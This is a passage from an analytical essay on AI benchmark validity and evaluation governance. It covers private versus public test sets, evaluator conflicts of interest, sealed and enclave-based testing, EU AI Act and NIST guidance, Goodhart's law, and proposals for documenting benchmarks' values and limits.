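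The researchers compared a market with 13 public benchmarks to one in which all 13 were private. In the runs with language models, making the benchmarks private brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on ten of them but widened the gap on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the runs with fixed rules, the gap changed in the same direction as in the language model runs for 12 of the 13.

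Keeping test questions private could make a score less valid. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge, and a public clinical benchmark gives knowledge 70% of the weight. Its benchmark score is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. If the private questions happen to weight the two abilities equally, the model scores 0.65 on the private test, though it is no better for patients.

This result depends heavily on how the simulation represents privacy, which is by changing the weights in a benchmark's score. That change stands in for several effects, including contamination. When the private tests kept the public weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. The researchers also chose each benchmark's weights themselves and based customers' needs partly on their own judgement. They did not check whether any real private set differs from its public counterpart in this way. In the runs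 with fixed rules, adding a benchmark of specialist knowledge at the start stopped the gap from widening for clinical and legal reasoning.

Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions. Designers can easily act on this hypothesis by checking that their private questions test the same mix of abilities as the public ones.

### Curators who also sell training data

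Some companies that run private tests also do business with the developers they rank. Scale AI sells training data and runs the SEAL leaderboards, which use secret questions and its own expert graders. Bansal and Maini point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that Scale AI has listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. Such a company has an incentive to write tests that suit its customers. It could also favour them unintentionally if the same experts wrote a model's training examples and graded its answers.

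Bansal and Maini simulated this unintended bias with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the experts at two rival companies. Each expert wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same Mistral model on each set. Both experts then compared the two copies' answers to 805 new queries. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, and Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time. In Elo ratings, GPT-4o put its own copy 7 points ahead, and Claude put its own copy 81 points ahead.

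The ranking depended on which model graded the answers, but the experiment can't show which grader was biased. Both graders may favour their own copy if Claude's is slightly better, but if the copies are equally good, GPT-4o may be neutral and only Claude biased. Human experts might also favour their own style less than the models do. Bansal and Maini report no such effect in the real SEAL rankings.

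They propose that private evaluators declare their financial ties to developers, and that people who provide training data should not also run the evaluations. Disclosure would have let FrontierMath's contributors decide whether to take part. It helps leaderboard readers less, because they learn that bias is possible but not how large it is or whom it favours.

### Sealed examinations

Cruz and Aji propose an examination that stays secret only until every model has taken it. The organisers publish the rules and scoring method in advance but not the questions or the types of task. They also publish a hash of the encrypted test, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. Developers then submit a final version of their model, and the organisers run every model under the same conditions. Afterwards, they release the questions, the scoring code and the results.

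This design prevents developers from training on the questions and lets outsiders look for errors soon after the test. It also prevents the selective publication that Singh and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena, because each developer must commit to a single entry. Wohnig and colleagues propose a continuous version, PeerBench, which replaces some of its questions in every round and can release the old ones for research.

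Sealed examinations are expensive because each one needs new questions. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* roughly estimated that creating FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. New questions also make scores harder to compare over time, since a rise from 60% to 70% might only mean that the second test was easier. A company that doesn't share its weights can let the organisers send questions to its servers, but the organisers have to trust the company about which model answers. Releasing the questions would be irresponsible if they contained information useful for building weapons.

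### Hiding items and weights from each other

Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which a model's owner wants to keep private some information that an evaluator needs, and the evaluator wants to keep private some information that the owner needs. For example, the evaluator may need proof that the tested model is the one customers will use, while the owner wants to hide details of the version. The owner may in turn want to see the questions behind a bad score, while the evaluator wants to keep them secret so that they can be reused.

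Trask and colleagues address part of this problem with a secure enclave, a computing environment that encrypts its memory so that even the operator of the computer can't read it. The test has four main steps:

1. One side starts the enclave, and the chip signs a hash of the software running inside.
2. Both sides check the hash against the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer uploads the model's weights, and the evaluator uploads the questions.
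4. Both sides approve the code, and the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

In a pilot, evaluators from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had ever processed, taken from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Such a system adds less than 5% computing overhead, and Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code reviews are now the main bottleneck.

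The evaluators still had to trust Google. An enclave is secure only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together to break it. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the enclave's software. Some of its code also remained closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google would have had to subvert its own security system to read the questions, a much bigger step than looking at a server log, but the evaluators couldn't completely rule it out.

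Double-blind testing doesn't help outsiders find errors in the questions. It also doesn't guarantee that the public will see a bad result, because the two sides agree in advance who receives the results.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Whether outside evaluators can publish a bad result depends largely on their agreement with the developer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

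OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These agreements make it harder for a company to hide an unfavourable result completely, but readers can't easily tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a report that appears three months after a model's release is too late for customers who have already chosen the model. Anthropic compares METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal powers and answer to a regulator. METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it is examining.

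## Relying on scores in decisions, and who is responsible

A customer who gets an evaluator's report in time still has to decide how to use it. Suppose a hospital wants a system that reads patients' messages and flags the urgent ones for a nurse. A university team has published a benchmark of such messages, an outside evaluator has tested a developer's system on it, and the developer quotes the score to the hospital. Each person who relies on the score makes a further inference from it.

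| Who relies on the score | Inference added | What would test it | Who can run the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test designer | Good answers on these items show an ability to recognise urgent messages | New items, error analysis, comparison with other tests | Any researcher with the items |
| Evaluator | The score describes this system, not one lucky run or prompt | Repeated runs with varied prompts | Anyone with access to the same version |
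| Developer | A system with this score is safe enough to release | Tests for rare, severe errors | The developer, and outsiders it lets in |
| Buyer | The system will work with this hospital's patients and nurses | A trial on the hospital's own messages | The hospital |
| Regulator | Systems that meet the rule are acceptable on the market | Incident reports and results from many sites | The regulator, if the law gives it access |
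| Patient | An urgent message will reach a nurse in time | Records of what happened to past messages | The hospital, if it keeps them |

Guidance often covers only part of this chain. NAAIMES (2026), which an international network of government AI bodies published to advise outside evaluators, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or how to interpret its results. Most threats to construct validity arise in those two steps, though the limit is reasonable for a technical document. Canada's industry department (ISED) adds in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that disclosure varies with an evaluator's position and interests, so a buyer may not receive the details needed to check the evaluator's part of the chain.

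*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for checking claims about AI, separates claims about constructs from claims about observable outcomes. "This system flags 90% of our urgent messages" is about an observable outcome, so the hospital can check it by having nurses read a sample of messages, which gives it an advantage over the test designer.

### Why a sound comparison may not justify a purchase

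Suppose system A flags 93% of the benchmark's urgent messages and system B flags 90%, with equal false alarms and enough items to rule out chance. This supports the claim that A is better on messages of this kind. It doesn't show that A is better than the hospital's present arrangement, or that missing 7% of urgent messages is tolerable. Faulty items also affect comparisons less than they affect the scores themselves. If some answers in the key are wrong, both systems may lose about the same number of marks, leaving their order unchanged. But the hospital needs to know what share of urgent messages a system actually catches, and the wrong answers distort that figure.

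Two systems with the same score can also fail in different ways. One might miss a random 10% of urgent messages on each run, while another always misses the same 10%, perhaps those about strokes. A hospital could run the first system twice and flag 99% of urgent messages at least once, though with more false alarms. A second run wouldn't help with the other system, but the hospital could send every message that mentions stroke symptoms straight to a nurse. The hospital can't tell which system it has from the average score on a single run.

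Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports evidence on this from 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded instructions, introduced faults such as timeouts, and asked models how confident they were. They call the combined result reliability, in the engineering sense of working dependably. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only marginally. The researchers describe the findings as preliminary, and these models are no longer the best available. They also argue that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person but too low for one that acts alone, and this point doesn't depend on the trend.

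### What a pass mark means for a different population

Choosing a pass mark is another value choice, because it means deciding how many missed messages to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. The same pass mark can also mean something different when the hospital's messages differ from the benchmark's.

Suppose the benchmark has 500 urgent and 500 routine messages. The pass mark requires at least 90% of flagged messages to be urgent, because nurses stop trusting a system that raises too many false alarms. The system flags 450 of the urgent messages and 25 of the routine ones, so it passes with 450/475 ≈ 95%.

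The hospital receives 10,000 messages a month, of which only 200 are urgent. With the same error rates, the system flags 180 urgent messages and 490 routine ones, so only 180/670 ≈ 27% of its flags are correct. For 90% of its flags to be correct while it still catches 180 urgent messages, the system could flag no more than 20 of the 9,800 routine messages, or about 0.2%. At that rate it would raise about one false alarm on the benchmark, so a 90% standard at the hospital requires a pass mark of roughly 99.8% on the benchmark.

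Setting separate limits for missed messages and false alarms would solve this problem, because neither rate depends on how common urgent messages are. Both rates can still depend on who writes the messages. For example, the system might catch 92% of urgent messages from fluent writers and 72% from other patients. If the other patients wrote 10% of the benchmark's urgent messages, the system would catch 90% overall. At a hospital where they write 40%, it would catch 84% and miss 32 of 200 urgent messages a month instead of 20.

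Whether the hospital should buy the system also depends on how nurses would use it. If they currently read all 10,000 messages in order of arrival, reading the 670 flagged ones first could be a great improvement, provided they still read the rest. If nobody will read the unflagged messages, the system could be dangerous.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act largely lets the provider of a high-risk system, the company that puts it on the market, decide what score is good enough. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but the article sets no number and names no benchmark. The Commission only has to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare the accuracy level and metrics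 in the instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Recital 74* urges them to do so without misleading statements.

Other articles come closer to construct validity. Article 9 requires providers to test against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose. Article 10 requires test data to be sufficiently representative and to take account of the setting and people the system is for. A provider that tested only on fluent writers would have trouble meeting this requirement if it sold the system to a hospital where many patients write less fluently. Article 26 requires the hospital, as the deployer, to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system. These articles make the responsibilities fairly clear but not the standard of proof. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte,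 Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the difficulties of applying the robustness rules and is meant to inform the missing standards and benchmarks.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A provider that followed an official harmonised standard would be legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard had appeared, on quality management.

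### Benchmarks and general-purpose models

The Act uses benchmarks differently for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Article 51 sets extra requirements for models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Regulators are to assess these capabilities with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The Act also presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations).

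Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model by its own decision, including benchmark results, the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power and the number of users. The Act doesn't set a threshold score or specify how to show that a benchmark measures high-impact capabilities. A fixed score would also become outdated as models improve, because high-impact capabilities are defined by reference to the most advanced models. Eriksson and colleagues note that, under the Act, the advisory board and scientific panel are expected to contribute to developing benchmarks.

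The computing threshold is easier to check than a benchmark score but is a cruder proxy for capability. A developer that trains more efficiently could produce a very capable model while staying below 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The Commission could still designate that model using other evidence, so benchmarks matter most for capable models below the threshold. Responsibility begins with the provider, which must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, and the Commission makes the designation.

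Under the safety and security chapter of the July 2025 Code of Practice, companies that sign it should run evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity here means that results are a suitable proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Signatories also define levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, justify why a risk is acceptable, include a safety margin, and assign responsibility for systemic risks to particular parts of their management. With some exceptions, they must also use independent external evaluators.

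The company therefore has to defend its own threshold, which is more than Article 51 requires. But the Code is voluntary, and the European Parliament points out that following it doesn't create a presumption of compliance. The Act's own duties are binding, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendments didn't postpone the ones for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

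### NIST's voluntary guidance

The main American guidance explicitly addresses the inference from a benchmark score to its use. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced a draft called AI 800-2, written mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. Under the draft, as Smith (2026) describes it in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should record the construct and the intended use of the results, then say whether each benchmark measures what they want to know or is only a proxy. They should also report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark's scope.

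The draft recommends automated benchmarks for structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and describes them as less suitable for tasks that involve people. For the hospital, a benchmark could therefore help to shortlist systems, but only a trial with nurses could show how a system and the staff work together.

AI 800-2 is stronger on validity than Article 15 but much weaker on responsibility, because it is voluntary and nobody has to answer for ignoring it when they make a claim. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance and regulatory compliance, and asks NIST to acknowledge readers without technical training. A hospital manager who sees only a score and a green tick is one such reader.

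A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is more useful to buyers. It describes a four-stage method in which an organisation starts with its own objectives and builds an assessment around them. This makes the buyer's inference explicit, but the buyer still chooses the objectives. A hospital that wanted to save nurses' time and a patient who feared a missed stroke would probably design different tests. Civil rights groups commented on AI 800-2 in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), but commenting on national guidance doesn't let a patient challenge one hospital's pass mark.

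### What carries over from human testing

Educational and psychological testing has an older division of duties between test developers and users. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), from three American professional associations, treat validity as support for a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. A user therefore cannot assume that a test validated by its developer for one interpretation and use is valid for others.

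Several of the duties in the 2014 Standards transfer well to AI:

- The test developer states which interpretations the evidence supports and warns users about likely ones that it doesn't.
- A user who wants to use the scores in a new way has to justify that use, with new evidence if necessary.
- Whoever sets a pass mark documents the reasons and the procedure.
- The developer revises the test when changes in the subject or new research threaten its validity.

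If the university team built its benchmark to compare research models, the hospital is putting the score to a new use by basing a purchase on it, and the team doesn't have to prove that the score suits the hospital. A vendor that advertises the score to hospitals is promoting that use and should share the burden of proof. This seems fairer than holding the benchmark's designers responsible for everything others do with their work, but it still requires them to speak up about misuse they can foresee.

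The 2014 Standards give test takers rights to information and fair treatment, and ways to challenge a score, because a pupil who takes an exam is usually the person whom the result affects. These rights suit AI testing badly, because patients bear the consequences when a medical model is used on the strength of its benchmark score. If AI testing copied the rules directly, the developer could contest a bad score, but patients would gain no rights.

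Human testing also relies on a separation of roles that is often missing in AI. Pupils don't write their own exams, mark them, choose which results to publish or decide on their own admission, whereas an AI company can do the equivalent of all four. A developer can also update a model without notice and keep the same product name, so a score from March may describe a system that is no longer available in June.

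### The scarcity of good examiners

Rechecking and replacing tests takes skilled people. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that too few experts can write questions hard enough to distinguish the best models, and that the shortage gets worse as models improve. They describe a benchmark score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias such as contamination, ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. If B falls by half, the noise doubles. B is a weighted sum of how well the items separate leading models. An item contributes most when its difficulty is close to those models' ability, and less if it has leaked or developers have trained for it. Easy items stop contributing as models improve, so designers need harder and more expensive replacements. A company that pays for them captures only part of the benefit to regulators,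 buyers and the public, and so spends too little.

Esposito and Zhang use pay data from micro1, a platform that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI, as evidence of scarcity. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15–25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

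The data show that this platform pays more for difficult work. They don't show how many people can write good benchmark items, since the tasks include other kinds of training and evaluation work. The claim that only an "evaluative 1%" can do this is an assumption. Mathematics is a partial exception to the argument, since benchmarks of unsolved conjectures need no expert-written answers.

Esposito and Zhang also use "validity" in a narrower sense than construct validity. B measures how well a benchmark separates leading models, and a test could do that perfectly while measuring the wrong thing. Their model puts that failure in ξ, which a higher B doesn't reduce. A test that every leading system passes can't rank them, but it may still be what a hospital needs, for example to check that the system it buys recognises a plainly described heart attack. Ordinary nurses could write many of the items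 for such a test, so the shortage of elite experts limits research rankings more than it limits local checks.

### Publishing procedures but not live items

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current test items private but publishing who runs the benchmark, how they choose experts, how they test for contamination and when they retire items. They would also require companies that use scores to show regulatory compliance to disclose when the benchmark was last substantially updated. In their model, a benchmark loses validity faster when its items are published, but publishing its procedures improves renewal by making the organisation more accountable.

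The model can't serve as evidence for this policy, because the direction of both effects is an assumption. It also leaves out the errors that outsiders find in published items. If it included them, publication could raise or lower validity, depending on whether errors or leaks do more damage.

The policy is still sensible if the organisation publishes items once it retires them and lets independent reviewers see those still in use. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new government version of it, a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. A public body has less reason than a company to favour one developer, though it still needs a budget for new items every year.

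### Goodhart's law and the duty to recheck

A private, well-written test can still lose validity once people have a reason to raise its scores. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. Similarly, optimising a benchmark score can change the link between the score and the construct, so earlier evidence of validity may no longer apply.

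Suppose a model's score is S = Q + T, where Q is its quality and T is the effect of preparing for that particular test, which is independent of Q. If the standard deviation of Q across models is 10 points and that of T is 3, S and Q correlate at 10/√(10² + 3²) ≈ 0.96. Now suppose buyers start to choose by score, and some developers prepare much more than others. If the standard deviation of T rises to 10, the correlation falls to 10/√200 ≈ 0.71, and the average quality difference behind a 10-point lead falls from about 9 points to 5.

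If preparing for a benchmark raises every model's score by 8 points, the ranking stays the same, but a pass mark of 80 now admits models that would otherwise have scored only 72. A researcher who checks only whether rankings are stable would miss this, although it may matter more to a regulator.

Despite Goodhart's law, a score can remain a useful target if the easiest way to raise it is to improve the system. The risk that the score stops reflecting the system's quality increases with the rewards for scoring well. Esposito and Zhang add that larger rewards also give developers more reason to influence which items a benchmark includes. Completing an assessment can become a target too. A writer in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that organisations can become good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

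No single party can recheck validity alone, because each sees a different part of the change. The designer can write fresh items and compare the scores with those on the old ones. Only the developer knows whether it trained for the test or updated the model. The hospital can find urgent messages the system missed, but only if someone reads a sample of those it didn't flag. A workable rule would make whoever changes something responsible for the new evidence. A developer that releases a new version would retest it, and a hospital that extends the system to a children's ward would run a new trial there. Gradual drift has no obvious moment of change, so it would need a fixed review date and a regulator with the power to enforce it.

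## Proposals for stating values, omissions and responsibilities

Anyone who rechecks a benchmark needs a record of what its designers claimed, what they left out and who is responsible for it. Several research groups have proposed forms, checklists and frameworks for this record. The proposals differ in what a designer has to write down, who checks it and what happens if it is missing.

### Starting from the claim

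The framework in *Measurement to Meaning* starts with the claim someone wants to make. That person first decides whether the claim is about something directly observable or a construct, such as reasoning, and then checks whether the test measured the same thing. If it didn't, they work out whether the score supports the claim directly or only through a construct.

The main worked example uses GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest claim is that a model can answer such questions. This is what the test measured, so the claimant mainly needs to show that the questions cover those subjects and that the result holds in other settings. A broader claim isn't limited to multiple-choice questions, so it also requires evidence that the scores predict performance on questions without answer options. The broadest claim is that the model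 has general reasoning abilities that transfer beyond human specialisms. This claim is about a construct, so it requires a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to observable results, which researchers don't yet have for AI.

A buyer can apply this method to a benchmark that someone else built, and a flawed test can still support a modest claim. But the framework's ratings of the evidence are subjective, as the paper acknowledges, and a company faces no penalty if it never states its claim precisely. Under the framework, validity also depends on the consequences of using a score, and a badly chosen threshold can make a claim invalid. The three steps don't specify whose interests should determine that threshold.

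*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Meta, proposes a more conventional form. Designers answer 27 questions about who made an evaluation, what it measures, where the data came from, how the scoring works and why anyone should trust the result. Some answers are mandatory, mainly those that other researchers need to repeat the evaluation. Designers also state the evaluation's purpose, such as improving a model during development or judging whether it is ready for release. Stating the purpose is useful because a test built for quick feedback may miss the rare failures that matter most after release. None of the form's five sections is devoted to values or responsibility, though designers can mention biases among the known limitations.

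Bordes and colleagues filled in the form for three well-known benchmarks built by other people. For the image collection ImageNet, they estimated that 5% of the labels are wrong, noted a bias towards Western contexts and advised against using the benchmark for medical imaging or fairness. ImageNet's own designers would have had less incentive to be this frank. For HumanEval, a coding test, they left the fields for size and data splits blank, although they mentioned the test's 164 problems under limitations.

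### Scoring benchmarks against a checklist

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) assessed 24 benchmarks made by others against 46 criteria covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. At least two team members scored each benchmark, giving 0 points for ignoring a criterion, 5 for acknowledging it, 10 for partly meeting it and 15 for fully meeting it. The team publishes the results on a website where the benchmarks' designers can dispute them.

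The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design but 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results, and 14 neither repeated their tests nor reported uncertainty. MMLU, one of the most widely used, scored lowest, at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0.

Under several *BetterBench* criteria, designers should document their normative assumptions, explain how people should and shouldn't use the score, describe the limitations and name a contact person. However, *BetterBench* doesn't assess construct validity, because that would take experts in each benchmark's field. It also gives all criteria equal weight. A benchmark that fully meets 10 of the 14 design criteria and ignores the other four scores 10 × 15/14 ≈ 10.7, above the 10 points that the team considers reasonably good. Those four could be the definition of the concept, its translation into tasks, the involvement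 of experts and the guidance on using the score.

The team also filled in the checklist for *BetterBench* itself, as an example. It answered "yes" to the item on documenting normative assumptions but left the justification blank.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, adapted the approach to medicine. Their checklist, MedCheck, also has 46 criteria, and they applied it to 56 medical benchmarks. A language model proposed a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each criterion from public documents, and three language-technology researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected the scores. They found these problems:

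- 49 benchmarks (88%) did nothing about contamination.
- 37 (66%) had data that were not diverse or representative enough.
- 31 (55%) had no clear audit or expert review of the data.
- 28 (50%) didn't follow any formal medical standard, such as the ICD classification of diseases.
- 25 (45%) didn't include safety and fairness in the design.
- 19 (34%) measured only one quality, such as accuracy.

Some of these problems are more serious than others. A benchmark of advice for worried parents may have no use for diagnostic codes, but any public benchmark can end up in training data. The percentages may also be less precise than they look, because reviewers who start from a model's proposed score may hesitate to change it.

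MedCheck, like the benchmarks it assesses, overlooks patients. Its 12 design criteria cover the involvement of medical experts and the needs of language model researchers, but none covers the involvement of patients, so a benchmark could get full marks for design without consulting any patients about what good advice is.

### Whose data, whose benchmark?

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) addresses this omission more directly by distinguishing source users, whose writing and judgements go into a benchmark, from target users, whose needs its scores are supposed to reflect. For a test built from medical licensing exams, the source users are exam writers, while the target users might be clinicians in many countries. A clinic in Nairobi can't determine whether the score applies there just from knowing where the questions came from.

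Nayeem and Rafiei audited 16 resources. Eleven were text benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU, DROP, BoolQ, TruthfulQA and the medical test MedQA. The other five were large collections of captioned images, which developers often use for training.

A search of the text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between countries found that American forms made up between 62.4% (MedQA) and 94.4% (TruthfulQA) of the matches. Without spelling, American forms still had a majority in eight of the 11 benchmarks, but not in MedQA, MMLU-Pro or the science test ARC-Challenge.

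The forms appeared in only 7.6% of TruthfulQA's items, compared with 78.1% of DROP's, so these shares need some care. The audit also counts "7 pm" and miles as American, although people in Britain use both. The results show that one set of conventions dominates, but they overstate how specifically American it is.

To test whether the conventions affect scores, the researchers rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by turning "April 21, 2025" into "21 April 2025". DROP's exact-match rule accepted only a third of the rewritten answers. The score on its more lenient measure, which gives credit for shared words, fell from 100% to 77.2%. This loss came entirely from spelling, because reordering a date keeps the same words. TruthfulQA, which compares an answer with lists of correct and incorrect ones, was more tolerant. On most measures the results didn't change, even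 though the rewritten answers were less similar to the listed correct ones.

The DROP result comes from 12 pairs of answers, all chosen because the original answer got full marks, so the score could only stay the same or fall. This shows that the scorer can reject a correct answer, but not that real models lose many marks this way. DROP's questions are about a passage, and a model that copies its answer from the passage would usually match the expected form.

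For the image collections, Nayeem and Rafiei counted references to countries, by name, nationality or city, in captions and related text. The United States came first in four of the five collections, with 13.6% to 21.2% of the references that software could assign to a country. In the fifth, CC12M, Iceland came first with 10.2%, perhaps because of repeated content from a few websites, and the United States had 10.0%. Europe, North America and Oceania together accounted for 60.9% to 76.5% of the references.

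A country's share of references closely followed its share of economic output, with an average correlation of 0.78. Output explained about 61% of the variation between countries, while population explained only 25%. The shares also varied by language. In a comparison using Wikipedia captions, the American share fell from 20.0% in English to 8.5% in a mixture of French, German, Spanish and Japanese, but the ten largest economies still had 53.5% of the references. The method counts the places people mention rather than where they took the photographs, so an American's picture captioned "my back garden" doesn't count towards the American total.

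Finally, two reviewers read the public documentation for all 16 resources and scored it on six topics. They distinguished topics that the documentation only mentions from those it describes in details that others can inspect, such as a data field or a scoring rule. Nayeem and Rafiei recommend that designers report on the same six topics.

| Field | What the designer states | Resources that mention it | Resources with inspectable details |
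|---|---|---|---|
| Source users | Who produced the content, and how the designers collected it | 16 | 16 |
| Target users | Which people and settings the score is meant to represent | 16 | 0 |
| Annotators | Who wrote the labels, with their expertise, location and pay | 9 | 0 |
| Locale | Which spellings, dates, units and varieties of language appear | 4 | 1 |
| Valid alternatives | How the scoring treats correct answers in another form | 12 | 11 |
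| Metadata | Which web addresses, language tags or country fields others can check | 6 | 5 |

The zero for target users is the most important result, though the standard may be too strict. Inspectable details about sources could simply be a list of websites, but for target users, a designer might have to publish separate results for each group the benchmark claims to represent, and few designers have tried. Even so, a sentence saying that a test is "for clinicians" gives a buyer almost nothing to check.

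DROP got full marks for documenting how it treats valid alternative answers, although its exact-match rule had rejected two thirds of those Nayeem and Rafiei tried. Designers can score well in a documentation audit by publishing a rule, even if the rule is unfair. Publication still helps, because Nayeem and Rafiei could not have tested DROP's rule if its designers had not released it.

### Whether anyone fills in the forms

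Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation Cards* that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. Their system therefore uses software and a language model to collect information that is already public. Next to each score, it shows which fields are missing, but it gives no grades.

| Proposal | What the designer provides | Who checks it | What follows if it is missing |
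|---|---|---|---|
| *Measurement to Meaning* | The claim and the evidence for it | Whoever relies on the claim | The claim lacks support |
| *Eval Factsheets* | Answers to 27 questions | Nobody in particular | No penalty |
| *BetterBench* | Material that meets 46 criteria | The research team | A lower public score |
| MedCheck | Material that meets 46 medical criteria | A language model and three researchers | A lower score in the review |
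| *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* | Six fields | Two reviewers, once | A lower score in the audit |
| *Evaluation Cards* | Almost nothing beyond what is already public | Software | A visible gap next to the score |

None of these teams can compel anyone to take part. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept only benchmarks that meet certain criteria or reach a minimum score, and that government contracts could reward better reporting. The EU AI Act's requirement to declare accuracy applies to the providers of AI systems, not to the designers of the benchmarks they cite.

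*Evaluation Cards* provides the broadest evidence on how complete documentation is. The team gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information in the team's 28-field scheme, equivalent to three fields. The fields for the score itself were nearly always filled in, but the field for a plan registered before testing was always empty.

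The 10.7% figure probably exaggerates the problem. Many of the fields come from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an entry there. The median benchmark therefore probably has no entry, though its original paper may contain much of the missing information. A buyer who relied on the database would still not see that information.

The evidence about individual results is stronger. 96.5% of them lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. The team also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported a model's result on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers supplied none. A lack of information can't explain the difference, because the developers ran the tests and so had the settings.

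There is much less evidence that documentation improves decisions. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues complain that developers report scores on good and bad benchmarks alike without mentioning the difference in quality, as Anthropic did with GPQA and MMLU when it announced Claude 3. But that announcement came before *BetterBench*, so it can't show whether publishing quality scores changes what companies do. The *Evaluation Cards* team interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and one called the time it saved "huge". Saving time is useful, but it doesn't show that readers choose better models or make fewer unsupported claims. A fairly simple test would be to give some buyers a score alone and others the same score with its documentation, and compare what they choose.

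### Giving affected people a say

A form can record whose values a benchmark represents, but the designers may still have chosen those values alone. In participatory design, people affected by the results help make the choices. A written definition of the kind Wallach and colleagues recommend makes it easier for them to take part.

People affected by a benchmark can take part in its design at three points. When designers of a medical benchmark define the construct, patients might insist that good advice includes advice they can afford to follow. When designers choose the items, patients can supply questions in their own words, with the spelling mistakes and gaps in detail that questions written by doctors tend not to have. When designers set the weights, patients can say how many needless trips to hospital they would accept to avoid one missed emergency. H-Bench, the scheme that bases weights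 on stakeholders' preferences, covers only the third point.

*BetterBench*, which its team regards as a benchmark for benchmarks, is an example of partial participation. The team interviewed more than 20 people from five groups: policymakers, model developers, benchmark developers, model users and AI researchers. It turned the needs they described into criteria, then revised the criteria after further feedback. The participants were unpaid volunteers. None of the groups was for people affected by a model they don't use, such as patients whose hospital has bought one.

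The method also limited what the participants could change. The team scored benchmarks only on criteria that its members and the interviewees agreed on. This is sensible for a list of minimum standards, but it excludes disputed value choices. If patients had wanted every medical benchmark to publish its error weights and developers had objected, the assessment could have left out that demand.

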